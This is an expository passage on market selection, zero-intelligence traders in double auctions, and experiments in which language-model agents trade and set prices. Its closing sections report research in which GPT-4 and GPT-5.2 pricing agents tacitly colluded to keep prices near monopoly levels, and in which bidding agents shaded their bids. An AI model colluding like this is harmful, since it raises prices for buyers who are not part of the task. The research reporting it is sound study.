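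Easley and colleagues prove that if none of a Bayesian's models is the true one, her share of wealth shrinks to zero in competition with any no-regret learner. If ε is the size of her error, the time until she falls behind a rival with logarithmic regret is at most proportional to 1/ε³. They simulated a million rounds in which the true probabilities were 0.7 and 0.3 but the Bayesian's closest model was 0.8 and 0.2. She held half the wealth about half the time during the first 10,000 rounds, and later almost none. Her opponent's options included the correct probabilities, which made its task easier than the theorem requires.

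A Bayesian with a correct list can still do badly if she updates carelessly. Suppose that in each round she gives either 10 percent too much or 10 percent too little weight to her old beliefs, at random. One error of each kind multiplies the weight of old evidence by 0.9 × 1.1, or 0.99. So although the errors average out to zero, old evidence loses weight, and after 1,000 rounds it typically counts for less than 1 percent of what it did. She keeps changing her mind in response to recent weather, never settles on the correct model, and her regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Smaller errors have the same effect, but more slowly.

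Blume and Easley's earlier results suggested that markets favor Bayesians, and they do favor perfect Bayesians. But a trader who considers only a short list of possible probabilities of rain will include the exact one only by luck or by already knowing a good deal about the weather. A trader without that knowledge is safer with a no-regret rule.

### Two compromises

A Bayesian also adapts slowly when the true probabilities change. Suppose she considers two models, one that puts the chance of rain at 0.75 and another that puts it at 0.25. The first is correct for 2,000 rounds, and then the second becomes correct. By then she favors the first model by odds of about 3^1000 to 1, and she needs another 2,000 rounds to return to even odds.

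Easley and colleagues propose adding 1/t² to the weight of every model after round t and then rescaling the weights so that they sum to one again. After 2,000 rounds, no model's weight can be below about 1 in 4 million, and about 28 rounds of new evidence can overcome a weight that low. The additions shrink so quickly that they do little harm if the odds never change, and regret then very probably stays below a constant. If the odds do change, regret grows with the number of changes times the logarithm of T, as long as the new odds are also on her list.

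Their other rule is for a trader whose list may not include the truth. He bets like a Bayesian while calculating what a no-regret learner would have earned. If his Bayesian bets fall far enough behind, he switches to the no-regret rule for good. When the list includes the truth, the chance that he ever switches is at most 1 in T, where T is the planned number of rounds. When it doesn't, his regret grows at most slightly faster than the square root of T.

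That guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because regret here is the logarithm of a loss. Suppose the trader has three equally weighted models, always puts at least 10 percent of his wealth on each state, and plans to play for 100,000 rounds. After 100 rounds, he would switch only if the no-regret rule would have made him about 10^67 times as rich as he is. His average regret would be low in the end, but he could lose nearly everything to a rival before he switched. Switching is a sensible idea, but a trader who cares about survival would want to do it much sooner.

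### Price takers in a stable world

These theorems assume that traders are price takers, meaning they ignore their own effect on prices. That is reasonable for a small trader but not for one who is about to own the whole market. If Ann and Ben each have half the wealth, Ann pushes up the price of rain by betting on it. Her wealth would grow fastest in the next round if she bet about 57 percent on rain instead of 60. She would then gain on Ben a little more slowly than the price-taker formula predicts.

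Most of the results also assume that the odds stay the same in every round, regardless of what happened before or what the traders do. If the odds change often enough, the trader who was closest to the truth last year may not be closest this year, and selection never has time to finish. Easley and colleagues' rule for handling changing odds helps only if the trader has already thought of the new odds.

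Finally, a trader's winnings determine how much he can bet next, so small differences in learning speed compound into large differences in wealth. Easley and colleagues note that payoffs in auctions and online retail often add up instead of compounding, so a slow learner there may keep earning a little in every round without being driven out.

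## Efficient markets made of random traders

A market can be orderly even if nobody in it learns or goes broke. In 1962 the economist Gary Becker showed this for the law of demand, which holds that people buy less of a good when its price rises. The consumers in his model chose what to buy at random.

### Demand without reasons

*Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory* explains that Becker's consumer is equally likely to pick any point on his budget line, the set of purchases that use up exactly the money he has. If he has $100 to spend on bread and other things, and a loaf costs $1, he buys anything from 0 to 100 loaves, and 50 on average. At $2, he can afford at most 50 and buys 25 on average. One such consumer might buy 10 loaves at $1 and 40 at $2, but a thousand of them will almost certainly buy fewer at the higher price, because they can afford fewer.

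The consumers don't have to be equally likely to pick every point. If they spend a fraction α of their income I on bread on average, and bread costs p, they buy an average of

αI / p

loaves each. This is exactly what someone would buy who always spent the fraction α on bread. When α is one half, the average random consumer buys the same things as the shopper who maximized pounds of rice multiplied by pounds of beans. An economist could therefore model the whole crowd as one sensible maximizer, though nobody in it is maximizing anything.

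Individual random consumers sometimes contradict themselves. About one time in nine, a random shopper facing the two sets of rice and bean prices in the earlier example makes a pair of choices that no objective can explain. He passes the other eight times, so passing such a short consistency test is weak evidence that someone is rational. Experimenters have therefore used Becker's random consumer as a standard of comparison.

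The economist Israel Kirzner objected that Becker had not eliminated rationality. *Irrational Behavior and Rational Addiction* (Langlois, 2009) recounts the exchange. Becker's consumers take the price as given, so the model shows how they respond to a price of $2 but not how the price came to be $2. If bakers can't sell all their bread at that price, somebody has to notice and charge less. Removing rationality from the whole market would require random sellers as well as random buyers, and some rule for turning their offers into prices.

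### Smith's classroom auction

In the 1940s, Edward Chamberlin let students walk around a classroom and haggle in pairs. *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency* (Gjerstad and Shachat) reports that prices were volatile and the students missed some of the possible gains from trade. In *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior* (1962), Smith changed the rules so that everyone heard every offer.

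In the first of his ten experiments, 11 students acting as buyers each received a card showing the most they could pay, with amounts from $3.25 down to $0.75 in steps of 25 cents. Another 11 acting as sellers received cards with the same amounts, showing the least they could accept. Nobody saw anyone else's card. At any time, a buyer could shout a bid, such as "Buy at $1.00," or a seller could shout an ask, such as "Sell at $3.60," and anyone on the other side could accept. After a trade, the buyer and seller dropped out until the next period, when everybody started again with the same card. Economists call this kind of market a double auction.

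In competitive equilibrium, these students would make six trades at $2.00. The cards also allowed other outcomes. As Smith pointed out, the $3.25 buyer could buy from the $3.25 seller, the $3.00 buyer from the $3.00 seller, and so on, making 11 trades with no gain. The students made five trades in the first period, at an average price of $1.80, and six in the fifth, at an average of $2.03. The typical difference between a trade's price and $2.00 fell from 24 cents to 7 cents.

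Prices moved strongly toward equilibrium in eight of the ten experiments. In one of the exceptions, every seller's card read $3.10, so the equilibrium price was $3.10, but the trading price stayed about 20 cents higher. The students were trading for imaginary money and saw little point in selling for no profit. When Smith ran a similar market with real money, including a nickel for each trade, every trade in the third period was at $3.10.

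Smith wrote that he could not imagine a real market approaching equilibrium without some kind of learning. That was a natural conclusion, since his students had several periods in which to learn.

### One line of code

Sunder (2022), in *The Importance of Structural Rationality*, recalls how he came to doubt this. After the stock market crash of 1987, which many blamed on computerized trading, he taught a course on trading programs at Carnegie Mellon. His students first traded with each other in a double auction with an equilibrium price between $82 and $86, and their prices soon settled in the low eighties. They then wrote programs to trade for them and wanted to compete against one of his.

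Sunder and his colleague Dhananjay Gode wrote a trading program with a one-line strategy. As a seller, it asked a random price between its cost and $200. As a buyer, it bid a random price between zero and what the unit was worth to it. In a market of twelve copies, six buyers and six sellers, prices jumped around more than the students' prices but also ended up near the equilibrium. Allocative efficiency was about 99 percent, almost the same as in the students' market. Gode and Sunder assumed they had made a programming error and spent months looking for it, but none of the many bugs they found changed the result.

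*Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (Gode and Sunder, 1993) reports an experiment that compared human traders with zero-intelligence traders, which are programs that post random prices. *Zero intelligence in economics and finance* (Ladley, 2012) describes the design. Gode and Sunder set up five markets with different supply and demand, and ran each with three kinds of traders: graduate business students, unconstrained programs and constrained programs. The unconstrained programs drew any whole number from 1 to 200 as their price and could lose money. The constrained programs drew from the same range but never posted a price at which they would lose money. The students had four minutes per period, and the programs had 30 seconds. Each trade canceled all outstanding bids and asks, so everyone had to post new ones.

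| Traders | Allocative efficiency | Prices |
|---|---|---|
| Students | Close to 99 percent | Soon settle near equilibrium |
| Constrained programs | Close to 99 percent | Scattered at first, nearer equilibrium by the end of each period |
| Unconstrained programs | About 90 percent or less | Never settle |

Gode and Sunder concluded that a double auction is efficient largely because of its structure, whatever the traders' motives or intelligence. But the students' individual profits showed a weak tendency to move closer to equilibrium levels from one day to the next, while the programs' profits did not, because the programs didn't learn from earlier days.

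### Why the right people trade

Take three buyers who value a unit at $10, $7 and $4, and three sellers whose costs are $2, $5 and $8. The largest possible total gain is $10, which they get if the first two buyers trade with the first two sellers. The equilibrium price is between $5 and $7.

Unconstrained traders, who bid and ask anything from $0 to $10, will all trade eventually. The buyers then have goods worth $21 that cost $15 to make, so the gain is $6 no matter who traded with whom. Efficiency is 60 percent, and it falls short of 100 percent only because the $4 buyer and the $8 seller traded when they should have stayed out. If they had been a $6 buyer and a $7 seller, efficiency would have been 90 percent. Even unconstrained traders may therefore do well when few of them should stay out, or when the ones who should stay out reduce the total gain only slightly.

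Suppose the traders refuse to lose money but there is no auction. Buyers and sellers meet at random, and each pair trades if some price would suit both. The $4 buyer may meet the $2 seller, and the $10 buyer the $5 seller. The $7 buyer is then left with the $8 seller, and they can't trade. Even in this bad outcome, the total gain is $7. The total can't fall below $6, and it averages about $7.80.

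An auction raises the average further. Suppose a computer repeatedly picks one buyer and one seller at random. The buyer bids a random amount between zero and his value v, the seller asks a random amount between her cost c and $10, and they trade if the bid is at least as high as the ask. If v is greater than c, the chance that they trade is

(v − c)² / (2v(10 − c))

The chance that a random bid meets or exceeds a random ask is 40 percent for the $10 buyer and the $2 seller, but only about 6 percent for the $4 buyer and the same seller. Pairs with a lot to gain therefore tend to trade first, though nobody is trying to find the best partner. The traders' combined gain averages about $9.10 out of a possible $10, and they get the full $10 about 73 percent of the time.

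Sunder gives a more general reason why the losses are small. Suppose a seller has one unit that cost nothing to make. One buyer values it at $1, and a huge number of others value it at β, which is less than $1. If the seller gave the unit to someone at random, it would almost certainly go to one of the others, and if β is close to zero nearly all the gain would be lost. But if everyone bids at random up to their own value and the highest bid wins, the best of the other bids will be very close to β. The first buyer then loses with probability β, and the loss costs 1 − β. Average efficiency is

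1 − β(1 − β)

which is never less than 75 percent, its value when β is one half. Rivals who value the unit at 10 cents rarely outbid the first buyer, while rivals who value it at 90 cents often do but waste only a dime. Letting the seller post random asks too, as in a double auction, raises the worst case to 81 percent.

The same process explains why the last prices in a period are near the equilibrium. The $10 buyer and the $2 seller might trade at any price between $2 and $10. Once they have left, the only possible trade is between the $7 buyer and the $5 seller, and its price must be between $5 and $7.

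### Efficient, but at the wrong price

Gode and Sunder counted this narrowing as convergence. Gjerstad and Shachat disagree, because the programs start from scratch every period and prices scatter again. They ask whether anyone would say the price of wheat had converged on a day when a contract sold for $624 in the morning, $371 ten minutes later and $736 after that, just because the last sale was near equilibrium. In their simulation of 150 periods with constrained random traders, the median standard deviation of prices was 8.53, compared with 1.70 in the later periods of a comparable market with people.

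*Zero is Not Enough* (Cliff and Bruten, 1997) showed that random traders' average price can also be far from equilibrium when supply and demand are asymmetric, and that the gap can be calculated in advance. Suppose six buyers each value a unit at $10, and 12 sellers each have a cost of $4. The equilibrium price is $4, because at any higher price the six sellers without a customer would undercut the others. In the simple auction above, a bid and an ask that cross both lie between $4 and $10. If the price is equally likely to be either one, it averages $7. All six buyers get their units, so efficiency is 100 percent, but the average price is 75 percent too high. When Smith's paid students traded in a similar market, where all the sellers had the same cost, their prices had fully converged to the equilibrium price by the third period.

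This failure is serious for an economist who wants to forecast prices. Cliff and Bruten therefore gave the random traders an elementary form of machine learning. The resulting "zero-intelligence-plus" traders produced markets significantly more like those with people. Gjerstad had similar success with another learning rule. A seller in his model uses earlier bids and asks to estimate how likely a buyer is to accept each possible ask, then chooses the ask with the highest expected profit. Buyers choose their bids the same way. With these traders the median standard deviation was 1.74, almost the same as with people. But these traders still try to maximize expected profit, so their success shows only that traders can do without perfect foresight.

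*On the Behavioral Foundations of the Law of Supply and Demand* (Brewer, Huang and colleagues, 1999) describes a market in which random traders' prices don't even narrow. In an ordinary experiment, the buyers and sellers with the most to gain trade and leave, so the range of possible prices shrinks. Brewer and colleagues prevented this by passing each value or cost to another participant as soon as someone used it in a trade, or after two minutes if nobody did. This kept supply and demand the same however many trades took place. The participants, 16 Caltech undergraduates in each of three experiments, didn't know about this arrangement.

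At any moment in the first market, supply equaled demand at a price between 55 and 60. The students' first 100 trades averaged 81, with a standard deviation of about 9. Their last 93 trades averaged 63, with a standard deviation of about 2.5. Brewer and colleagues also ran about 1.5 million trades between random programs. Those trades averaged 78, with a standard deviation of 26 that never fell. Random traders had seemed to converge in the earlier experiments only because they were running out of trading partners.

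The students' final price was still above 60. In another market that should also have settled between 55 and 60, their price ended at about 76. Brewer and colleagues attribute these high prices to how fast units circulated. A buyer with a high value usually trades quickly, and his value then goes to someone else, so high values come up more often than low ones. When Brewer and colleagues counted each unit as many times as it had come up, they calculated an equilibrium close to the students' prices. To their surprise, it was also fairly close to the random traders' average, 80 against 78 in the first market. So random traders can sometimes get the average about right in a market where values are continually reassigned, but no trader there could count on a price near that average.

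Most real markets are more like Brewer and colleagues' market than Smith's, because new buyers and sellers keep arriving all day. The evidence therefore gives little reason to expect random traders to produce a steady price in them.

### Is refusing a loss part of the market?

Gode and Sunder described the limit on their constrained programs as a budget constraint that the market imposes. Gjerstad and Shachat object that no market does this. An exchange might well stop a buyer from bidding more money than he has, but Gode and Sunder's rule stops him from bidding more than the unit is worth to him. To enforce that, the exchange would have to find out how much he values the unit and confiscate any money he had beyond that amount. The rule describes the traders' preference not to make themselves worse off. Gjerstad and Shachat conclude that the efficiency comes from the traders' rationality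 as well as the auction, because the unconstrained programs used the same auction and did worse.

They are right about what the rule means. In the example of three buyers and three sellers, unconstrained traders gain $6 whether they meet at random or in an auction. When traders refuse to lose money, the auction raises the average gain from $7.80 to $9.10. Because the auction helps only when traders refuse to lose money, it makes little sense to ask how much of the $9.10 is due to the auction alone.

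Sunder now says openly that his traders have enough judgment to avoid losses, but he considers this requirement so weak that it is hard to distinguish from a market rule. In some markets it is a rule. Smith told his students never to trade beyond the limit on their cards, which he modeled on the limit orders that customers leave with stockbrokers. A broker told to pay no more than $50 for a share has to obey even if he has no opinion about what the share is worth. The customer still has to choose that limit sensibly. If he chooses badly, the auction will allocate shares efficiently according to the limits it receives, but the shares will go to the wrong people.

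The surviving claim is that a market can be efficient even if its traders are only rational enough to avoid losses. To avoid a loss, a trader only has to compare one price with her own cost, while maximizing profit requires her to compare every price she could ask.

### Traders who never tire of trying

The programs can also make a bad offer without penalty and try again, which people often can't do. In the simple auction, the $10 buyer and the $2 seller agree on only 40 percent of their tries, but have a better than 99 percent chance of agreeing within ten. The $7 buyer and the $5 seller agree on about 6 percent, so they need 79 tries for the same chance. If each trader had to draw one random price and keep it, most such pairs would never trade.

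*Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* examines this case, in which traders can't redraw their offers after each trade. Refusing to trade at a loss is then no longer enough to make the market efficient. The market's rules matter more, and the double auction does better than other ways of trading in sequence. Learning also matters more, raising efficiency sharply when traders have to keep their offers but lowering it slightly when they can redraw them. One reason for the slight drop might be that a trader who has learned what others will pay holds out for a better price and sometimes misses a deal, whereas a random trader soon makes an acceptable offer by chance.

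Traders don't need to redraw every offer after every trade, but efficiency depends on how often they do. Random trading therefore works better on a stock exchange than in a housing market. A program can replace an order thousands of times a day, while a family selling its house has only a few chances to negotiate with each buyer and so needs to choose its price carefully.

### Two goods instead of one

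In all of these experiments the traders' values and costs come from a list, and a trade doesn't change what the next unit is worth. *Convergence of Double Auctions to Pareto Optimal Allocations in the Edgeworth Box* (Gode, Spear and Sunder, 2004) studies a more realistic case. Suppose some people have mostly bread and others have mostly cheese, and everyone wants some of each. The more cheese a person has, the less bread he will give up for another slice.

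Each random trader proposes terms for a small swap, choosing only among terms that would leave it better off. When the highest bid exceeds the lowest ask, the swap takes place at the midpoint. This continues until no further swap could make both sides better off. Economists call such a result Pareto efficient, and the contract curve is the line of all such results. In four simulated economies with different tastes, the random traders always ended up on the contract curve, or within half the size of a single swap. This was almost inevitable, because at any other point some small swap would still benefit both sides, and with enough tries the traders would find one.

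But the contract curve includes every result from the bread owners getting nearly all the gain to the cheese owners getting nearly all of it. Competitive equilibrium is one point on the curve, and the random traders ended up near it. They tended to swap on terms roughly halfway between the worst that each side would accept, which leads to a slightly different division of the goods than in equilibrium. The last prices in these examples were still close to the equilibrium price. The equilibrium model would therefore have correctly predicted that the traders would use up the gains from trade, but it would have been somewhat wrong about who got them.

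Gode and colleagues also had 28 people trade red and green chips. A red chip sold for 0.64 green chips on average, above the equilibrium price of 0.49, so buyers of red chips did worse than in equilibrium and sellers did better. All but two participants ended up better off than they started. The participants walked around the room and bargained in pairs, much as Chamberlin's students had, so this isn't a good test of the double auction.

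The results get weaker when several markets are linked. Sunder reports that efficiency falls if traders can hold inventory between markets. A middleman who refuses to buy at a loss may still end up with goods that nobody wants.

### Random orders on a stock exchange

Most modern stock exchanges use a version of the double auction with an order book, a list of unfilled bids and asks that stay in place until someone accepts or cancels them. Ladley describes a simulation by Tim Bollerslev and Ian Domowitz, who varied how many orders the book could hold, from one to six, while keeping the same constrained random traders. With a longer book, prices were steadier, trades happened sooner, and the gap between the best bid and the best ask was smaller. Since the traders were the same in every case, the rules must have caused the difference. Isolating the effects of rules is probably the best use of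 random traders. An exchange considering a new rule can first test it on simulated traders who won't respond strategically.

*The predictive power of zero intelligence in financial markets* (Farmer, Patelli and Zovko, 2005) compared a model of this kind with data from the London Stock Exchange. Traders in the model place orders at random, and the orders accumulate in an order book. The model uses the rates at which orders arrive to predict features of the market, such as the gap between the best bid and the best ask. It accounted for most of the variation in this gap across stocks.

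That is impressive for a model with no strategy in it, but someone has to measure the rates first, and in a real market they depend on what traders know and want. If bad news makes everyone cancel their bids, the model can help predict how much the gap will widen, but only after someone enters how many bids are gone. The model also isn't meant to predict whether the share is worth its price.

### The same people under different rules

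Smith had tested the effect of rules on people too. In one of his markets, where the equilibrium price was $2.25, only sellers could make offers, as in an ordinary shop. He expected high prices, and in the first period five buyers did pay between $2.69 and $2.80. The price then dropped as the remaining sellers competed for buyers who could pay less, and the last two trades were at $2.00. The early buyers saw that they had overpaid and began refusing high offers, and for the next three periods the average price was below equilibrium. When Smith let buyers make bids again, prices moved back up to about $2.25.

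The rules mattered, but random traders could not have reproduced this result because it depended on buyers remembering that they had been overcharged. A rule can affect people by limiting which trades are possible and by changing what they learn, and random traders capture only the first effect.

Price controls can separate the two. Suppose the equilibrium price is $84 and the government forbids prices above $90. In the standard theory this has no effect, since everyone can still trade at $84, but in experiments with people it does affect prices. Ladley reports that Gode and Sunder reproduced five of seven such effects with random traders. The ceiling removes the highest asks, so random traders' prices are lower on average. But when experimenters imposed the control after people had already settled at the equilibrium price, it had no effect on prices, because by then nobody was asking more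 than $90.

So random traders describe people best when they are new to a market. Timothy Cason and Daniel Friedman compared three models of the double auction with data from students. They also found that the random model was good at predicting the order of trades and the results of inexperienced groups, though none of the three adequately explained how prices form. Sunder suggests using the random model for early trading and the equilibrium model for the final outcome.

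These auctions are efficient mostly because of their structure, provided that traders know their own values, refuse to lose money and can make many offers. Prices stay steady near equilibrium mainly because traders learn and undercut one another for profit. An economist can therefore be fairly confident that a double auction among barely competent traders will realize most of the possible gains from trade, but much less confident about what any of them will pay.

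## Markets in which AI agents trade and set prices

*Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) repeated the first of Smith's classroom auctions with AI agents built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. The agents chose their own bids and asks, and their prices settled less well than the students' had. Even programs that post random prices can make a double auction efficient, so one might have expected capable AI systems to do at least as well.

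### Smith's auction without the students

Eleven buyers and eleven sellers had the same limits as Smith's students, so the competitive equilibrium was again six trades at $2.00. On each turn, a computer randomly picked one agent that had not yet traded that round. The agent saw its own limit, the best bid and ask, and everything that had happened so far. It could improve on the best offer from its own side or accept the best offer from the other side. A round lasted up to 300 turns, and each market ran for five rounds. The agents were instructed to maximize profit, but they were free to trade at a loss.

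Struski and colleagues ran ten markets with each of three models: OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. All the agents in a market ran on the same model. In the table, price dispersion is the typical distance of trading prices from $2.00, as a percentage of $2.00.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency, GPT-5.4 mini | 79% | 86% | 89% | 89% | 91% |
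| Efficiency, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% | 70% | 66% | 58% | 72% |
| Efficiency, GPT-5.4 | 47% | 59% | 56% | 36% | 67% |
| Dispersion, GPT-5.4 mini | 27.6 | 18.2 | 12.6 | 13.6 | 11.7 |
| Dispersion, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7 | 20.6 | 25.7 | 20.9 | 28.1 |
| Dispersion, GPT-5.4 | 20.1 | 22.1 | 18.6 | 18.8 | 15.6 |
| Dispersion, Smith's students | 11.8 | 8.1 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 3.5 |

Only GPT-5.4 mini came close to matching the students' steady improvement, but its prices in the last round were still about as scattered as the students' had been in the first. Its markets were the most efficient by the end.

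Struski and colleagues give no efficiency figures for the students, who made between five and seven trades a round. The largest possible total gain in this market is $7.50. Five trades between the right people are enough to reach it, because the sixth would be between a buyer and a seller who both have a limit of $2.00, and would add nothing. In the fourth round, GPT-5.4 agents averaged 2.2 trades. If the agents with the most to gain had made those trades, efficiency would have been at most 64 percent. Actual efficiency was 36 percent, so the agents made too few trades and some of the wrong agents made them.

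### A penny at a time

Most improvements to the best offer were one cent, the smallest possible amount. If the best bid is $1.00 and the best ask is $3.00, traders who move a cent at a time need 200 turns to meet, which is two-thirds of a round. Any of them could accept the other side's price sooner but would give up some profit by doing so. Gemini agents accepted when the gap was about 50 cents on average. GPT-5.4 agents mostly waited until the gap was almost zero, and the round often ended before they accepted.

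GPT-5.4 mini's sellers were more patient than its buyers. Over 90 percent of the improvements to the best ask were a single cent, but nearly 40 percent of the improvements to the best bid were more than 25 cents. Supply and demand were mirror images, so buyers had no market-based reason to be more generous than sellers.

The agents also responded oddly to the first offer in a market. With GPT-5.4, after a buyer or seller made the first offer, the first agent to respond from the other side almost always offered exactly its own limit price, at which it would earn nothing. It could have started with a price more favorable to itself and conceded later.

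A higher cap on turns would probably have led to more trades. Struski and colleagues reply that a market that takes longer to settle is less efficient in the meantime, which is fair, but they chose the cap, and it hurts stubborn traders most. They also warn that they did not design the experiment to test the effect of model size, so the smaller model's success may have more to do with its particular habits than with its size. Newer models have since superseded all three models. The human benchmark is also limited because it comes from a single class of 22 students.

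A second experiment doesn't support the idea that smaller models trade better. In *Artificial Institutions*, Chupilkin (2026) put four buyers and four sellers in a double auction where each agent had only one turn per period. GPT-5 reached 89 percent efficiency and GPT-5 mini 80 percent. He then gave the same agents the same values and costs under other market rules. In a call market, everyone submits one sealed offer and a computer matches the highest bids with the lowest asks. Average efficiency across four models was 89 percent in the call market, 72 percent in the double auction, and 56 percent when agents bargained in random pairs. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 100 percent in the call market and 35 percent in the double auction. The call market probably did better partly because agents couldn't pass up a trade to wait for a better offer.

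Gode and Sunder's constrained programs reached about 99 percent, but under conditions too different to show that language models trade worse than random numbers. The programs could not trade at a loss, faced different supply and demand, and had their outstanding bids and offers cancelled after every trade. They also had plenty of chances to try again, while 22 agents sharing 300 turns get about 14 each. A fair comparison would have put random traders in the same market as the language models, which Struski and colleagues did not do. Still, a random trader can't fail as the GPT-5.4 agents did, because it never holds out for a better price.

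Chupilkin's results support Gode and Sunder's view that a market's rules matter a great deal. But under the same rules, efficiency ranged from 35 to 89 percent depending on the model, so the rules alone don't determine efficiency.

### A value that anyone can calculate

AI agents have done much better in some markets for financial assets. *LLM TRADING* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) used an experiment known for producing price bubbles when people trade. Traders can hold cash, which earns 5 percent interest per period, or shares, which pay a dividend of 0.40 or 1.00 with equal probability. After 30 periods, the experimenters buy back every share for 14. A share is worth 14 throughout, because 14 in cash earns 0.70 in interest, the same as the average dividend.

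Henning and colleagues ran three markets with each of six models, using 20 copies of the model as traders, and compared them with 19 human markets. In the human markets, the average price typically missed the true value of 14 by about 21. The typical error was 0.7 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.9 for GPT-4o, and about 5 for GPT-3.5, the worst of the six. Some models did not behave like textbook investors. Grok-2 produced a small bubble and a crash, and Gemini 1.5 Pro traded well below the true value.

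More recent models also push prices toward an asset's value. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), a simulated market came closer to the correct price as agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite replaced noise traders. This is a weak test, since the noise traders traded random amounts without regard to value.

Much of the contrast with the double auction probably arises because a trader in these markets can calculate the share's value from the instructions with one division. The equilibrium price in Smith's auction depends on 22 private limits, and each trader sees only one, so traders can discover the price only by making offers and seeing what happens.

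### Forecasts that come true

In many markets, the price depends on what people expect it to be. del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025), in *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, repeated an experiment in which six participants forecast a price for 50 periods and earn more the closer they get. In one version, high forecasts raise the price, as in a stock market:

price = (20/21) × (average forecast + 3)

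In the other, high forecasts lower it, as when farmers who expect a good price plant too much:

price = (20/21) × (123 − average forecast)

Each formula also includes a little random noise. In both markets, if everyone forecasts 60, the price is 60. If everyone forecasts 80, the price in the farmers' market is about 41, and the forecasters see at once that they were badly wrong. In the stock market, the price is about 79, so their forecast was almost right and they have little reason to change it.

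In the farmers' market, people usually settled at a price of 60 within ten periods. GPT-4 agents took 10 to 15 periods and GPT-3.5 agents about 25. In the stock market, people's prices swung widely and did not always settle. GPT-3.5's prices also swung widely, but more slowly, while GPT-4's quickly reached a steady level slightly above 60. GPT-4 was therefore steadier than people in the stock market, where errors confirm themselves, but no faster to settle in the farmers' market, where errors correct themselves. These results depended on how much of their own earlier reasoning the agents could see. When GPT-4 agents could see only their reasoning from the previous period, prices didn't settle in either market.

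In *Machine Spirits*, Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models in a similar stock market. The correct price was again 60, but participants had to forecast two periods ahead. Five of six human groups had produced bubbles, with prices often rising close to the limit of 1,000. Four of the models produced a bubble every time, and a fifth did so in 40 percent of its markets. Three others, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash, stayed at or very near 60. The remaining seven produced no bubbles, but most of their forecasts were biased.

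Saxena and colleagues conclude that bubbles come from models of moderate ability. A weak model doesn't extrapolate a trend aggressively enough to start one, and a strong model calculates that the price should be 60. Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, supports this conclusion because it formed bubbles when it reasoned before answering but not with its reasoning turned off. Several of the stronger models recognized the experiment, which dates from 2008, and this complicates the conclusion. But recognition alone didn't keep prices down, since OpenAI's o3 also showed signs of recognizing it and produced a bubble every time.

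### When the other traders are wrong

Each of those markets contained copies of a single model. When Saxena and colleagues put six different models in one market, bubbles formed in about half of 50 runs, although only two of the six models formed bubbles when trading only with copies of themselves. Henning and colleagues also ran three markets with a mix of models, and one had a bubble.

The stronger models didn't stop the bubbles, because they would have earned less by trying. Suppose five forecasters expect a price of 500 and the sixth correctly calculates that the asset is worth 60. If the sixth forecasts 60, the price is about 409 under the formula Saxena and colleagues used. A forecast that is off by more than 7 earns nothing, so the sixth forecaster does better by following the trend.

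Saxena and colleagues tested this by adding one stronger model to a market with five Qwen3-14B agents. Both Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Mini first forecast 60, then switched to following the trend. Gemini's written explanations described how the other participants seemed to be forecasting, and it earned 536 per period on average, compared with 388 for the Qwen agents in its markets. But bubbles rose and burst faster with Gemini in the market than without it. GPT-5 Mini switched more cautiously and slowed the bubbles down, but it earned 320, less than the Qwen agents in its markets.

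Even Gemini fell far short of the 1,300 that a perfect forecaster would have earned. So the rational-expectations model, which assumes that everyone forecasts as well as the facts allow, described Gemini almost perfectly among copies of itself but poorly among weaker models. An economist who had tested Gemini only among its own copies would have expected it to calm the market.

### Why a seller might not undercut

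In the pricing experiments, AI agents act for a few competing sellers. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, used a market with two sellers of slightly different products. Each unit costs $1 to make. If the sellers charge p₁ and p₂, seller i sells

100 × e^(4(2 − pᵢ)) / (1 + e^(4(2 − p₁)) + e^(4(2 − p₂)))

units. When each seller charges the price that earns it the most given the other's price, both charge $1.47 and earn $22.29. This is a Nash equilibrium, and studies of pricing algorithms usually treat it as the competitive level. A monopolist that owned both products would charge $1.92 and earn $33.75 on each.

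If both sellers charge $1.92, either can cut its price to $1.65 and raise its profit by about $7, to about $41, while the other's profit drops to about $20. If there is only one round, it should make the cut. But if the other seller responds by charging $1.47 from then on, the first seller will earn about $11 less in every later round than if both had stayed at $1.92. A seller who expects this response will leave its price at $1.92. Economists call this tacit collusion because it keeps prices high without any agreement.

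Fish and colleagues describe a 2020 study in which Emilio Calvano and three colleagues used Q-learning, a simple method in which a program keeps updating its estimate of each action's long-run value. Two such programs learned to charge more than the Nash price. When one cut its price, the other punished it with low prices and then gradually returned to the high price. But the programs needed long and costly training, and a competitor could easily exploit them, so it was unclear whether any business would use them.

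Language models don't need such training. Fish and colleagues gave two GPT-4 agents plain instructions to maximize long-run profit, showed them recent prices and results, and let them keep notes. The instructions didn't mention collusion, and the agents could communicate only through their prices. The agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level in 42 markets of 300 rounds each.

How far prices rose above the competitive level depended on the wording of the agents' instructions. When the instructions mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually sells more, the agents charged $1.69 on average. When the instructions instead repeated that profit was important, prices were substantially higher and profits were close to the monopoly level. When Fish and colleagues told agents to prefer earlier profits, the average price was again $1.69, although in theory sellers who care less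 about the future should find collusion harder to sustain. The agents' notes also mentioned price wars more often than before.

Fish and colleagues then tested whether worries about price wars were keeping prices up. They restarted the markets from an earlier round and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agents then set substantially higher prices, so the worry affects behavior. But it probably doesn't fully explain the high prices, since only 239 of about 88,000 sentences in the original plans mentioned a price war.

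The tendency persisted in newer models. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, using the instructions that stressed profit, and the average price was $1.79. They also tried auctions in which two agents bid for an item worth the same to both. Competitive bidders would offer its full value and earn nothing. Agents told that lower bids mean higher profits bid well below the full value, and each earned an average profit of 11.5 percent of that value.

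### What the agent gets to see

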